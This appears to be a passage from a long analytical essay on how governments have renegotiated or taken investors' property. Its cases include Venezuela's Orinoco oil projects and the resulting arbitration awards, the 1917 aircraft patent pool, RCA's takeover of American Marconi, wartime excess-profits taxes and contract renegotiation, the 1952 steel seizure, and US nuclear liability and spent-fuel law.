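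After the price rose, Hugo Chávez's government undid the bargain in steps. In 2004 it raised the royalty on the Orinoco projects to 16⅔%, arguing that the 1% rate had been a discount it was free to withdraw. In 2006 it added an extraction tax that, together with the royalty, took a third of the oil's value, and it also raised income tax on the projects. The state would now get about $13 of that same $40 before income tax. In 2007 a presidential decree required the state oil company, PDVSA, to hold at least 60% of each project.

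Total, Statoil, BP and Chevron gave up control and stayed. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused the terms and lost their investments.

### Winning an award and collecting it

ConocoPhillips sued Venezuela under an investment treaty, and in 2019 a tribunal at the World Bank's arbitration centre awarded it about $8.7 billion. A different tribunal had already awarded it about $2 billion against PDVSA for breach of contract. PDVSA agreed to pay the $2 billion in instalments but stopped in 2019, after paying a little under $800 million. By then ConocoPhillips had collected less than a tenth of what the two tribunals had awarded it. Exxon won $1.6 billion on its own treaty claim in 2014, but a review committee annulled most of that award three years later.

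Karl Sauvant and Louis Wells have argued that, because of treaties, governments can no longer easily renegotiate contracts. A company can now take the state to arbitration and win damages that include the profits it expected to earn, so they think governments should get the contract right the first time.

Venezuela's record goes against this in two ways. First, treaties were in force in 2007, but four of the six big companies still accepted worse terms, presumably because a smaller share of a working project was worth more to them than a lawsuit. Second, the $8.7 billion award came 12 years after the takeover. To a government that discounts the future at 10% a year, owing that amount in 12 years is equivalent to owing about $2.8 billion today, or about $1 billion at 20%. Chávez died in 2013, so the debt fell to his successors.

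Creditors went after the foreign property of PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, above all its American refining company, Citgo. An American court ordered Citgo's sale on their behalf. In January, Blum (2026) reported in *Paul Singer's Elliott positioned to win Venezuela's forced sale of Citgo Petroleum* that an affiliate of the investment firm Elliott was about to complete the purchase. ConocoPhillips is one of many creditors with a claim on the proceeds. Smaller investors have also kept winning in court. A divided appeals court in Washington upheld an award of more than $100 million to a Barbadian oil investor (Law360, *Split DC Circ. Backs Venezuela's $108M Arbitration Order*).

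Sauvant and Wells are therefore right that renegotiation is now costly. A state that wants to borrow abroad, or owns refineries there, has good reason to fear the cost. But it did not deter a government that had plenty of oil money and expected somebody else to pay.

### Venezuela in 2026

In January 2026 the United States captured President Nicolás Maduro and took effective control of Venezuela's oil industry. An interim government under Delcy Rodríguez began trying to bring the oil companies back. Venezuela changed its oil law that same month, but US sanctions stayed in place (Lopez, 2026, *Venezuela Reopened Its Oil Fields, and Exxon Has Still Not Said Yes*). In July the government added regulations that gave private companies a larger role in everything from drilling to selling fuel. World Oil's *Venezuela issues sweeping oil regulations to expand private sector role* (2026) called them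 the country's most significant oil reform in decades.

A new law is weak reassurance because Venezuela has rewritten its oil laws so often. The newer element is a deal between Washington and the interim authorities, under which buyers pay for Venezuelan oil into an account that the US Treasury manages, and Venezuelan officials have to ask for the money. Lee and Goodman (2026), in *US returns over $12 billion in oil proceeds to Venezuela*, report that sales, almost all of them oil, brought in $12.26 billion by the end of September and that nearly 99% of that had gone back to Venezuela.

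The account looks a little like the foreign deposit that Opp suggested a state could pledge to investors. It would be useless as collateral, since it held only $168.6 million at the end of September, about 2% of the ConocoPhillips award. But roughly $1.4 billion passed through it each month, and a government that seized an oilfield could have the next month's money held up, which would be a faster penalty than arbitration. However, the United States controls the account and has interests of its own. *US secures access for majority control of 65bbbl of Venezuelan oil* (Mishra, 2026) describes an agreement giving Washington majority control over about 65 billion barrels of reserves. A later Venezuelan government may well regard such terms as made under duress, and the companies that benefited from them as legitimate targets.

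Companies have so far signed many more agreements than they have built projects. Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, told a White House meeting early in 2026 that Venezuela was "uninvestable". Buitrago, Dang and Parraga (2026) reported in *Exxon advances talks to return to Venezuela's Orinoco Belt, sources say* that by September the company was negotiating to return and was interested in Petromonagas, the successor to the project it had lost in 2007. Simon (2026) reported in *Oil giant ExxonMobil left Venezuela years ago. Now it's considering a return* that Exxon signed a memorandum with the government and PDVSA in November to look at opportunities. Such a memorandum doesn't normally oblige anyone to drill.

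Companies that already had a stake in the country have gone further. Eni, the Italian oil company, signed an expansion in September that improved its chances of recovering more than $2.3 billion that Venezuela owes it, according to Offshore Engineer's *Eni's Venezuela Expansion Opens Path to Recover $2.3B Debt* (2026). Chevron never left, and on 8 December its Venezuelan ventures gave the drilling contractor SLB new and extended contracts, all of which depend on continued US sanctions approval, according to *Chevron Lines Up New Drilling in Venezuela* (Lopez, 2026). The contracts run for three years, a short commitment that fits the staged investment in Thomas and Worrall's model.

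According to *Who Can Pump Venezuela's Oil Now?* (Mann, 2026), the Venezuelan government counts 85 oil and gas deals, and output in October was about 1.16 million barrels a day. Venezuela produced around 3 million barrels a day in the late 1990s, when the royalty was 1% and the Orinoco plants were being built.

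## Aircraft, radio and war profits in the United States, 1917 to 1953

Libya and Venezuela could delay paying a foreign tribunal's award for years, but the US government normally obeyed its own courts, and the Fifth Amendment guaranteed just compensation for property it took. Between 1917 and 1953 the United States fought three large wars, and its armed forces badly needed things that private companies owned. Congress and the military mostly let the companies keep their property but tried to lower the price, often after the invention existed or the contract was under way.

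### The aircraft patent pool

A patent is a government promise that an inventor who discloses an invention may exclude everyone else from using it for a fixed time, then 17 years. Orville and Wilbur Wright got theirs in 1906 for balancing a plane by twisting its wings in opposite directions. By 1915 every manufacturer, including their rival Glenn Curtiss, used hinged flaps instead, but the courts had ruled that the patent covered flaps too. Bittlingmayer (1988), in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*, recounts that Curtiss then changed his controls slightly, so that the lawsuit had to begin again, and that Orville Wright sold out.

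The buyer, Wright-Martin, paid more than $1 million for the patent rights. In December 1916, when the United States was close to entering the First World War, it demanded 5% of the price of every plane that other manufacturers sold, with a minimum of $10,000 a year from each. According to NASA's *Model Research* (2024), the Army and Navy departments took the problem to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a government research body that later became NASA. One member suggested compulsory licences, but the committee instead asked Congress for $1 million to acquire basic aircraft patents by purchase or condemnation (compulsory purchase). Congress agreed in little more than a month.

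The committee told the manufacturers that it would rather not use that power. It proposed a pool in which every member would license its patents to the others and pay $200 for each plane it built. Wright-Martin would receive $135 of this, Curtiss $40 and the association running the pool $25.

Then the United States entered the war, and British and French missions arrived talking of ten times as many planes. At $135 a plane, Wright-Martin stood to make far more than anyone had expected in March. Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser describe this situation, in which the temptation to take grows with the profits. The committee responded by insisting on a cap. Under the final agreement of July 1917, payments to each of the two companies would stop at $2 million or when its patent expired. The following year the Navy secretary again raised the possibility of condemnation, and the members cut the royalty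 by half.

Wright-Martin had wanted a 5% royalty, or $500 on a $10,000 plane. It got $135, and later $67.50. American factories delivered 13,844 aircraft during the war, so a 5% royalty on $10,000 planes would have come to about $6.9 million. Bittlingmayer reports that the Wright and Curtiss companies had each received $2 million by 1933. Wright's share was roughly double the cost of the patent, though it came in over several years. Wright-Martin therefore lost most of a windfall, but probably not its investment. The government never spent the $1 million.

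The government was also slow to pay the reduced royalty it had promised on planes that it built itself or ordered from companies outside the pool. The manufacturers' association had to sue for the money, and it won.

### Whether the patents had blocked production

Officials justified all this by arguing that patent disputes were crippling American aviation. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that officials invented the blockage to get the condemnation power from Congress, then used it to force down the price of something the government itself was buying. In *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (Oxford University Press, 2014), they add that the Wrights had licensed their patent widely and never stopped Curtiss from building planes after beating him in court. They put the pool's royalty at about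 1%, while Congress in the same year treated 5% as a fair royalty on enemy-owned patents.

They have some support. Their survey of the industry, as summarised in *Patent Wars Sidebar*, found that production, patenting and investment were rising before 1917. *The Anti-Commons Revisited* (Barnett, 2016) also attributes the industry's slow start to causes outside the law. The aviation historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015), finds little solid evidence that the lawsuits did serious harm, although American pilots went to war in planes designed almost entirely in Europe.

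Katznelson and Howells doubted, apparently wrongly, that Wright-Martin had ever made its famous demand, because later accounts all traced back to two government letters. Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015), written by a technology trade association's patent lawyer, shows that the *New York Times* reported the demand on 19 December 1916. The company's president told the paper, "If they cannot pay the $10,000, they cannot make good airplanes." The Patent Progress article also cites a 1914 newspaper report that everyone in the business was afraid to act after the Wrights' court victory.

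That establishes that Wright-Martin made the demand, but not that it stopped anyone from building planes. The Army had ordered only 59 planes in the eight years before 1916, which is enough to explain why the industry stayed small. In 1916 it ordered 366 and received 64. Most of that shortfall must have built up before Wright-Martin wrote its letters in December, though fear of the older lawsuits may have contributed. There is therefore little evidence that patents blocked production, but good evidence that the threat of condemnation lowered the price. Bittlingmayer, who is much friendlier to the pool, also attributes its modest royalties to that threat.

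Katznelson and Howells hypothesize that the low royalties may have held back later invention, since patenting declined and sales barely grew for a decade. The loss of military orders is a more obvious cause. Within days of the armistice the government cancelled $100 million of aircraft contracts, and production fell from 14,000 planes in 1918 to 263 in 1922.

The pool lasted until 1975, and it is hard to see much long-term damage from it. The cruising speed of airliners rose from under 200 miles an hour in the 1930s to over 500 in the 1960s. Douglas's share of the US airlines' planes rose from zero in 1932 to 93% in 1944, then fell to 27% by 1965, so the members were still competing. Manufacturers that shared their patents could still make money by building better planes, but inventors with only a patent to sell did not have that option. NASA's history concedes that the pool favoured large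 companies at the small inventor's expense.

### The right to use any patent

The pool bound only its members, so the government relied on a statute for everyone else's inventions. A 1910 act had let patent owners sue the United States for using their inventions. In 1918 Congress extended the act to contractors' work for the government and made suing the government the owner's only remedy. The provision is now section 1498 of title 28 of the United States Code.

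When the government, or a company working for it, uses a patented invention without permission, the owner can neither sue the contractor nor get a court order to stop the work. Under the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases*, the owner may sue only the United States, in the Court of Federal Claims, for "reasonable and entire compensation". CRS (1989), a memo from the research service of Congress, treats this as taking a patent licence by eminent domain. In 1942 Congress made clear that the rule covered subcontractors, according to KEI's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US*.

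The statute therefore gives a patent owner roughly what the Libyan arbitrations gave most of the oil companies, a claim for money in place of control. This greatly reduces the price the owner can get, because an owner who could ground an air force might demand nearly everything the air force was worth, whereas one who can only sue for compensation gets what a judge considers a reasonable royalty.

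Compensation may also take a long time. The owners of the autogiro patents, which covered features of many military helicopters, sued in 1951 and asked for more than $67 million. They got about $32 million in the late 1970s. The inventor in *Martin v. United States*, who had patented a retractable landing gear in 1919, got nothing. Contractors were also somewhat less safe than the statute suggests. Bittlingmayer notes that government contracts customarily required the manufacturer to reimburse the government for any award.

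During the Second World War, Congress went further by allowing the government to lower royalties in licences that companies had already signed. The U.S. Supreme Court described the main purpose of the Royalty Adjustment Act of 1942 as cutting royalties from pre-war rates to rates that suited wartime volume. The Act gave a legal basis to the kind of royalty cuts that the aircraft committee had obtained by threat in 1917 and 1918.

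### Radio and the sale of American Marconi

In radio, the government objected to British ownership. The Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America was the largest radio company in the country. British Marconi had founded it, supplied its patents and still held 364,826 of its roughly two million shares, or about 18%. When the United States entered the war in 1917, the Navy took over the company's stations. Josephus Daniels, the Navy secretary, wanted to make radio a permanent government monopoly, but Congress refused.

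General Electric had spent more than $1 million developing the Alexanderson alternator, a generator that could send radio signals reliably across an ocean. British Marconi offered to buy 24 complete transmitters for $3,048,000 if it got exclusive use of the alternator, and later offered another $1 million towards development costs. Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) describes how two Navy officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, went to New York in April 1919 to stop the sale. They told the company's directors that it would give Britain a monopoly of world communications, and Bullard let it be known that President Wilson was interested. The directors voted to break off the talks, which left General Electric without a customer for the alternator.

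The officers then worked out a way to make up for the lost sale, which was worth over $3 million. General Electric would set up an American radio company, and the Navy would urge Congress to give it a monopoly of long-distance radio. The two sides had a draft ready by the end of May. Daniels read it when he came home from Europe and decided to consult the Cabinet and Congress first. The officers could not deliver the promise they had offered, and General Electric went ahead without it. Owen Young, who had negotiated for the company, later remarked that he knew of no executive department able to speak with authority on radio.

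American Marconi was in a worse position. Its president, John Griggs, told shareholders in an October 1919 circular, reprinted in Wireless Age's *A New and Powerful Wireless Company* (1919), that officials had a fixed objection to the British shareholding. The government's Shipping Board had awarded the company a maintenance contract on condition that it swear that American citizens owned most of its shares, which it could not do. The Navy still had the company's stations, but according to a 1922 account in Radio Broadcast, it was keen to return them to private owners as soon as the deal could be done.

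British Marconi's directors believed that Congress might ban foreign control of American stations, and in September they sold the company's shares in American Marconi to General Electric. No statute required the sale, and the government had taken nothing that British Marconi could sue over. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), a new company, took over American Marconi's business in November. Its charter barred foreigners from serving as directors and from voting more than 20% of the stock.

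American Marconi's remaining owners could exchange each $5 share for one RCA preferred share with a face value of $5 and one RCA common share. The old company also planned to pay them a dividend of 25 cents a share, and it kept most of the value of its patent infringement claims, including those against the US government. General Electric received as many common shares as all the old owners together.

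A later sale gives some idea of what the exchange was worth. In July 1920 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company paid $2.5 million for half a million preferred and half a million common shares in RCA, or $5 for one of each, the same pair that a Marconi shareholder had received. British Marconi received cash, at no more than $6.85 a share, because General Electric had set aside $2.5 million to cover both the purchase and its own investment in RCA.

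By that measure nobody was robbed, but the sellers gave up a share in growth that neither side had foreseen. Americans bought 100,000 radio sets in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923, and RCA held many of the patents. Shareholders who had swapped their stock still owned part of that business, whereas British Marconi had sold its stake.

The episode did not deter American investors. Westinghouse, General Electric's rival, joined RCA in 1921. The Navy was less happy with the outcome. RCA refused for a time to sell vacuum tubes to rivals that provided radio service to ships, and Hooper complained that its managers were behaving like the old Marconi company.

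### Taxes on excess profits

Most of the money companies gained from war came from orders, and only a small part came from patents and shares. To take back some of this money, Congress taxed excess profits, meaning those above a normal level, in all three wars. It used two definitions of normal profits. The first was a fair return on the money invested in the company, and the second was what the company had earned before the war.

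| War | Profit exempt from the special tax | Rate on the rest | Last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | In 1917, 7% to 9% of invested capital, plus $3,000 | 20% to 60% in 1917; up to 80% in 1918 | 1921 |
| Second World War | 95% of average profits in 1936–39, or up to 8% of invested capital | 90% from 1942; 95% from 1944 | 1945 |
| Korean War | About 85% of average profits in the best three years of 1946–49, or up to 12% of invested capital | 30%, on top of ordinary tax | 1953 |

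For 1943, a company that used its pre-war earnings owed

0.90 × (P − 0.95A − 5,000)

where P was its profit that year and A was its average profit in 1936–39. Suppose A was $1 million and P was $3 million. The excess was $2,045,000 and the tax on it $1,840,500. Ordinary corporate tax took 40% of the remaining $955,000, or $382,000. The company kept $777,500 of its $3 million, plus a claim to get a tenth of the special tax back after the war.

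A new company with $1 million invested and the same $3 million profit had no earnings from the 1930s on which to base its exemption, so only $80,000 of its profit was exempt. It would have owed almost 89% of its profit in tax, but Congress capped the combined taxes at 80%, so it kept $600,000. Congress let such companies apply for a more generous baseline and let all companies carry unused exemptions into other years, but the basic design still favoured businesses that had been large and profitable before the war.

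If investors expected an 80% tax to last, nobody would start a risky project like the earlier example with a 10% chance of success. Congress limited the damage by letting the tax lapse after each war, although it took three years to do so after the first.

In the summer of 1940, before the United States entered the Second World War, many companies were reluctant to build arms factories that might be useless within a few years. When Congress introduced the excess-profits tax that October, the same act let them deduct the cost of such a plant from taxable profits over five years, far faster than usual. They had good reason to ask for this, because a company that gets its money back quickly doesn't have to trust a later Congress. The government paid for about two-thirds of the new factories built during the war, and so bore the risk on those itself.

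### Bethlehem Steel and renegotiation

Besides taxing every company, including those that had not driven hard bargains, the government tried to recover profits from particular contracts. Its first large attempt failed. During the First World War, Bethlehem's shipyards had agreed to build ships for the government at cost plus a fee, and Bethlehem would also keep half of any savings below a generous cost estimate. Its profit, including this bonus, came to about 22% of cost.

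The government sued to get money back, arguing that it had signed under duress because it needed the ships and Bethlehem would not build them on other terms. In February 1942 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Bethlehem on all thirteen contracts. Justice Hugo Black, who plainly disliked the profits, pointed out that the government could have taken over the shipyards but had chosen to bargain. He said it was up to Congress to provide any protection the country wanted against profiteering.

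Congress did so ten weeks later. The Renegotiation Act of April 1942 let the heads of the military departments review what a contractor had earned and decide how much was excessive. Under the central provision, quoted in the Senate Finance Committee's *Renegotiation of Contracts* (1942), the government could withhold the excess from future payments or, if it had already paid, treat the excess as a debt the contractor owed. The original act had no formula for what counted as excessive.

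The act also applied to contracts signed before it was passed, if the final payment had not yet been made. Jacob and Jennie Lichter, who ran a construction business in Cincinnati, had won nine subcontracts in 1942 by competitive bidding, worth $710,244 in total. Four dated from before the act, and none mentioned renegotiation. Officials decided that $70,000 of the profit was excessive. The Lichters argued that none of it was excessive and that the act was unconstitutional.

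In *Lichter v. United States* (1948) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Renegotiation Act. The justices reasoned that if Congress could draft soldiers for a war, it could also take back excess profits from their suppliers. They acknowledged that officials could grossly abuse this power, but saw renegotiation as the alternative to putting all industry under government command. They also noted that the Lichters had not used the appeal to the Tax Court that Congress had provided.

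Contractors owed less than the excessive profit that officials found, because the government credited them with the tax they had already paid on it. The credit reduced the Lichters' bill from $70,000 to $27,019, or just under 4% of the price of their contracts. In the three cases that the court decided together, officials had found about $766,000 of excessive profit, and the companies owed about $157,000. Estimates of the total for the whole war exceed $10 billion before these credits, but much of that would have gone to the Treasury in tax anyway.

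*Bethlehem Steel* protects investors by requiring the government to keep its contracts even when they turn out to be very expensive, but *Lichter* weakens that protection by letting Congress change what those contracts pay, at least in wartime, while money is still outstanding. Contractors kept taking the work, perhaps because they still made a profit and the government could have compelled them. They were also better off than the owners of gold mines, who were never compensated after the government closed their mines in 1942. Congress revived renegotiation during the Korean War and kept it until 1979, so later military suppliers at least knew about it when they set their prices.

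### The steel seizure

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills without authorization from Congress. The steelworkers' union was about to strike, and the companies would not raise wages unless the government's price controllers let them charge about $12 a ton more. After the seizure, the companies' managers stayed in place and ran the mills on behalf of the United States.

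Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief, not on any statute. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed some requisitioning, but his administration considered its procedures too slow. The act came up again in 2026 in the government's dealings with AI companies.

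The steel companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Black wrote the main opinion, as he had in *Bethlehem Steel*, and again said that the power to act lay with Congress. He held that a president could not take private property on his own authority, even in an emergency, but that Congress could unquestionably authorise a taking for public use. Justice Robert Jackson, in a separate opinion that later courts have followed more closely, argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

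The steel companies got their mills back because Truman had seized them without authority from Congress. Eight days later he asked Congress for a law that would let him seize the mills again, but Congress refused. The strike lasted until late July, when the companies agreed to raise wages and the government let them charge about $5.20 more a ton.

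## Atomic energy in the United States

Congress backed federal control of atomic energy, unlike Truman's seizure of the steel mills. A 1946 law gave the government control of nearly the whole industry. There was little private investment to take, because the government had paid for the wartime bomb project itself. In 1954, Congress invited private companies to build reactors, and it soon had to offer them protection.

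### Government ownership

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material and promised just compensation to anyone who already owned some. This material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, can fuel either a power station or a bomb. The Commission also became the only lawful owner of any plant that could make enough of it for a weapon.

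A company could apply for a licence to use atomic energy, but not for an activity that would also produce fissionable material. This ruled out private nuclear power stations, because a uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs. The remaining licences gave investors little to rely on, because the Commission could revoke them at any time and holders had to hand over technical data that would help other companies enter the business.

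Congress also reserved the uranium in public land for the government, except where claims already existed. If someone later mined it, the Commission could demand the ore, paying for the work, including a profit, but not for the value of the ore in the ground. Saudi Arabia later bought out Aramco on a similar principle.

None of this broke a promise. The act's first section said that any atomic energy law would need revision from time to time, because nobody could yet tell how the technology would affect society. The government was also not looking for private capital, so it did not stand to lose the future benefits of investment that, in Thomas and Worrall's model, deter a government from expropriating.

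### Nuclear patents

Congress cancelled some private inventors' patent rights and promised to compensate them, but it was less generous to future inventors.

| Use of the invention | Existing patents | Later inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Only in making fissionable material or in atomic weapons | Revoked, with just compensation | No patent, but the inventor could apply for an award |
| Partly in those fields | No longer enforceable there, with just compensation | Patent not enforceable there, but the inventor could apply for an award |
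| Nuclear research | No longer enforceable there, with just compensation | Patent not enforceable there |
| Civilian atomic energy | Compulsory licence if the Commission found it necessary, at a reasonable royalty | The same |

The wartime patent statute had let owners sue for compensation. Under the 1946 act, they first had to apply to a Patent Compensation Board made up of the Commission's own employees, so the buyer made the first decision about the price. The Commission had to consider how useful and novel the invention was, how much the government had used it, and whether federal money had helped develop it. It could also consider what the owner had spent. An owner who thought the compensation too low could take half of it and sue for the rest. Awards for new inventions were discretionary, and on appeal judges had to accept the Commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported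 them.

The best-known claim came from Enrico Fermi and his Italian colleagues. In Rome in 1934, they discovered that slow neutrons are much better than fast ones at setting off certain nuclear reactions. They obtained an American patent on the process in 1940, and the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb depended on it. In 1953 the government paid about $300,000 for the rights, roughly 0.015% of the $2 billion or so that the wartime project had cost. The inventors shared what remained after legal costs.

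### Private reactors on government fuel

By 1954 Congress wanted nuclear power stations and hoped that private companies would pay for them. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let companies own and run reactors under a federal licence. It also narrowed the ban on patents, which under the U.S. Code's *Title 42* now covers only inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. Someone who finds a better way to make reactor fuel can therefore patent it. Congress kept compulsory licences for important civilian patents, at first only if the application was filed within five years. It later extended the period several times, finally to 1979.

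A reactor licence also had to leave the United States with title to all the fissionable material that the reactor used or produced, according to the statutory notes reprinted by CustomsMobile, a website that carries federal law. A utility could therefore spend heavily on a reactor and still be unable to own the fuel needed to run it. Congress dropped this condition in August 1964, and in the same law gave up any title the government held solely because of the 1954 rule.

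Utilities had a more immediate reason to hold back, which was that they could not buy enough private insurance to cover a severe accident. In 1957 private insurers would cover a reactor for at most $60 million, while a study for the Commission that year estimated that the worst accident it considered could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. A utility with several ordinary power stations would have risked losing all of them over an accident at one reactor, and reactor suppliers were exposed too.

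### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. A reactor's owner had to buy the $60 million of private insurance, and the government promised to pay up to $500 million more. The act capped liability for an accident at the total of $560 million. Congress was promising to bear part of a loss rather than to leave profits alone, but the promise served the same purpose of making investors willing to invest in a plant.

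People living near two planned reactor sites in the Carolinas challenged the cap, and a federal judge struck it down. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). The justices considered the cap a rational way to encourage private investment. They also thought the act gave victims something reasonable in return, an assured fund and a commitment from Congress to consider further help, whereas an uncapped claim against a bankrupt utility might be worth very little.

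Congress has since moved most of the cost from the government to the industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current terms.

| | 1957 | February 2025, large reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $500 million per site |
| Second layer | $500 million from the government | Up to $15.8 billion from the owners of all 95 covered reactors |
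| Limit on liability | $560 million | About $16.3 billion |

Reactor owners pay for the second layer only after an accident, up to $165.9 million for each reactor they own, including a 5% surcharge. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims of a very large accident could wait more than six years for the full amount. An arrangement close to the 1957 one still applies to reactors under 100 megawatts. Their owners buy at most $74 million of insurance, and the government covers further damage up to the old limit of $560 million.

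The power to offer this protection to new reactors expires periodically. In 2024 Congress renewed it for the fifth time, until the end of 2065. A reactor that already has the protection keeps it for as long as it operates, even if Congress lets the programme lapse. However, the amount the owner may have to pay after an accident can rise.

Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy, because owners save on insurance while others bear the largest losses. The 2011 Fukushima accident, in which three reactors released radiation, has caused more than $90 billion in public damage. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay more. Supporters reply that the system has cost taxpayers little and would compensate victims faster than ordinary lawsuits, partly because owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release.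 The largest set of claims so far, from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, came to about $71 million in current dollars.

The reply shows that victims may do better under the act than in an ordinary court, but it does not show that the cap costs nothing. Suppose each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that did $100 billion of damage. About $84 billion of that would be above the limit, so the cap would be worth about $840,000 per reactor per year. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the cap would be worth $8.4 million. The small payments to date are not enough to determine which figure is closer, because at either rate such an accident would probably not have happened yet.

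It is also uncertain how much the industry still needs the cap. The Congressional Research Service says the cap was crucial to the industry's beginnings and reports that companies still consider it a prerequisite for new reactors. *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argues that uncertainty over liability could stall new designs. Companies have an interest in saying so, and the United States has never had a commercial nuclear industry without the cap for comparison. Opponents have also objected to how Congress handled the renewal. Beyond Nuclear's *Price-Anderson Act renewal hidden from public* reports that the Senate passed an earlier 20-year extension in 2023 without a public hearing.

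No accident has yet caused public damage above the first layer of insurance. The promise has therefore been easy to keep, and the fact that it has lasted since 1957 is weak evidence of what Congress would do after a catastrophe.

### The contracts to collect spent fuel

The government's promise to remove nuclear waste has had a much harder test. After several years in a reactor, fuel is highly radioactive and needs isolation for up to a million years. Utilities built their plants expecting someone to take it away.

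In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress turned this expectation into a contract. Utilities would pay a fee into a Nuclear Waste Fund, initially a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold. In return, the Department of Energy would start disposing of their spent fuel by 31 January 1998.

In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate for a permanent underground repository for nuclear waste. Nevada opposed it, and the Obama administration halted the project. Congress has appropriated no new money for the repository since fiscal year 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). In May 2026 the country had about 99,000 metric tons of commercial spent fuel, nearly all of it still at the plants that had produced it, and was adding about 2,200 tons a year.

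The department has never collected fuel under the contracts. The utilities have had to store it in pools and in steel and concrete casks, and to pay for guards and radiation monitoring. They sued for these costs.

### Measuring the damages

The Department of Energy still says it will collect the spent fuel one day, so judges treat its failure as a partial breach, which leaves the contract in force. In an early case brought by three New England companies known as the Yankees, the U.S. Court of Federal Claims (2006) dealt with costs the companies had already incurred. A utility cannot claim all its future storage costs at once, so it has to return to court every few years.

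A judge calculates what the government owes by comparing the utility's actual costs with what it would have spent if the department had kept its promise. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims (2024) used this "but for" test in a case about the Vermont Yankee plant. The comparison depends on how fast the department would have collected the fuel. Under a slow schedule, a utility would have had to build some extra storage anyway, and the government would owe nothing for that storage. In 2008 an appeals court told the trial judge in the Yankees' case, Merow, to use the collection rate in a 1987 report.

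The government also tries to subtract whatever the utility gained. Judges allowed this in some earlier cases, for example where a utility had saved money by switching to more highly enriched fuel. But on 4 September 2026, the Yankees won an appeal over $145 million of storage costs from 2017 to 2021. Bureaucracy Times' *DOE's Nuclear Waste Breach* (2026) reports that the government wanted to pay nothing, because the companies' trust funds had earned nearly $185 million from investments over the same years. The judges answered that those earnings had not reduced the cost of storage. Federal rules had required the funds long before the breach, and any money left in them must eventually go back to electricity customers.

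This was the Yankees' fifth round of damages, and the first four totaled nearly $500 million. Connecticut Yankee had already asked for a sixth in April (Lotshaw 2026, *Nuclear Co. Seeks More Damages For DOE Disposal Delays*). All three companies have dismantled their reactors and exist only to look after the fuel.

By 30 September 2025, the government had paid $12.2 billion nationwide, including $8.9 billion to utilities that had settled and $3.3 billion to those that had won judgments, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2025 DOE Agency Financial Report* (2025). The department expects the total to reach between $50.8 billion and $56.5 billion. It assumes that Congress will change the law and pay for a temporary storage site, so the total could be higher.

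### Money without action

The courts have enforced the utilities' right to damages but have not made the government take their spent fuel. In 1997 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to order the Department of Energy to start collecting it, because the utilities could seek a remedy under their contracts. But the court barred the department from using the lack of a repository as an excuse, which made it much easier for the utilities to win damages later.

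The same court went somewhat further in August 2013, when it ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the licensing of reactors, to continue reviewing Yucca Mountain with money that Congress had already provided. The staff used nearly all of it to finish their safety report and an environmental study, and the review stopped short of a licence. The court could not provide more money because only Congress can appropriate it.

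Damages avoid this obstacle because they come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for paying claims against the United States, so Congress does not have to vote on each award. This makes the promise of money unusually reliable, but it also reduces the pressure to act, because the damages do not come out of the department's budget. In fiscal year 2025 the Judgment Fund paid $1.12 billion for spent fuel, about 20 times the $55 million that Congress gave the department to plan for storing and managing it. Few voters will notice the damages, which cost each American about $3 a year, but people in Nevada would certainly notice a repository.

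The courts also let the utilities stop paying the waste fee for a service they were not getting. The department suspended the fee in 2014, after utilities and state regulators sued. The Nuclear Waste Fund was already large by then, and it held $52.2 billion in September 2024, according to Bowen and Ponangi (2026), in *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors*.

Private companies have not been able to step in either. Two of them obtained federal licences for temporary storage sites in Texas and New Mexico, but both states objected. The Supreme Court overturned a ruling against the Texas licence in 2025, yet neither developer plans to go ahead over a state's opposition. In January 2026 the department asked states to volunteer to host nuclear campuses, which could include waste disposal, and in July it chose five finalists from 26 applicants.

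### A weaker promise for new reactors

The damages did change the government's behaviour in one respect. About 17 years ago the department began using a different contract for new reactors. Bowen and Ponangi note that under this contract the department does not have to finish collecting a reactor's fuel until ten years after the operating licence and any extension expire. For a typical reactor, that would be about 70 years after it opens.

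If the department then fails to collect the fuel, it may owe nothing, because the new contract excuses delays caused by "acts or inaction of Congress". Such delays led the department to break the original contracts. If it does have to pay, the new contract limits damages to $5 million a year in 2008 dollars. The Yankees' latest award works out at about $9.7 million a year for each company. The department published the original contract in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but never published the new text there, and it does not seem to have explained the changes.

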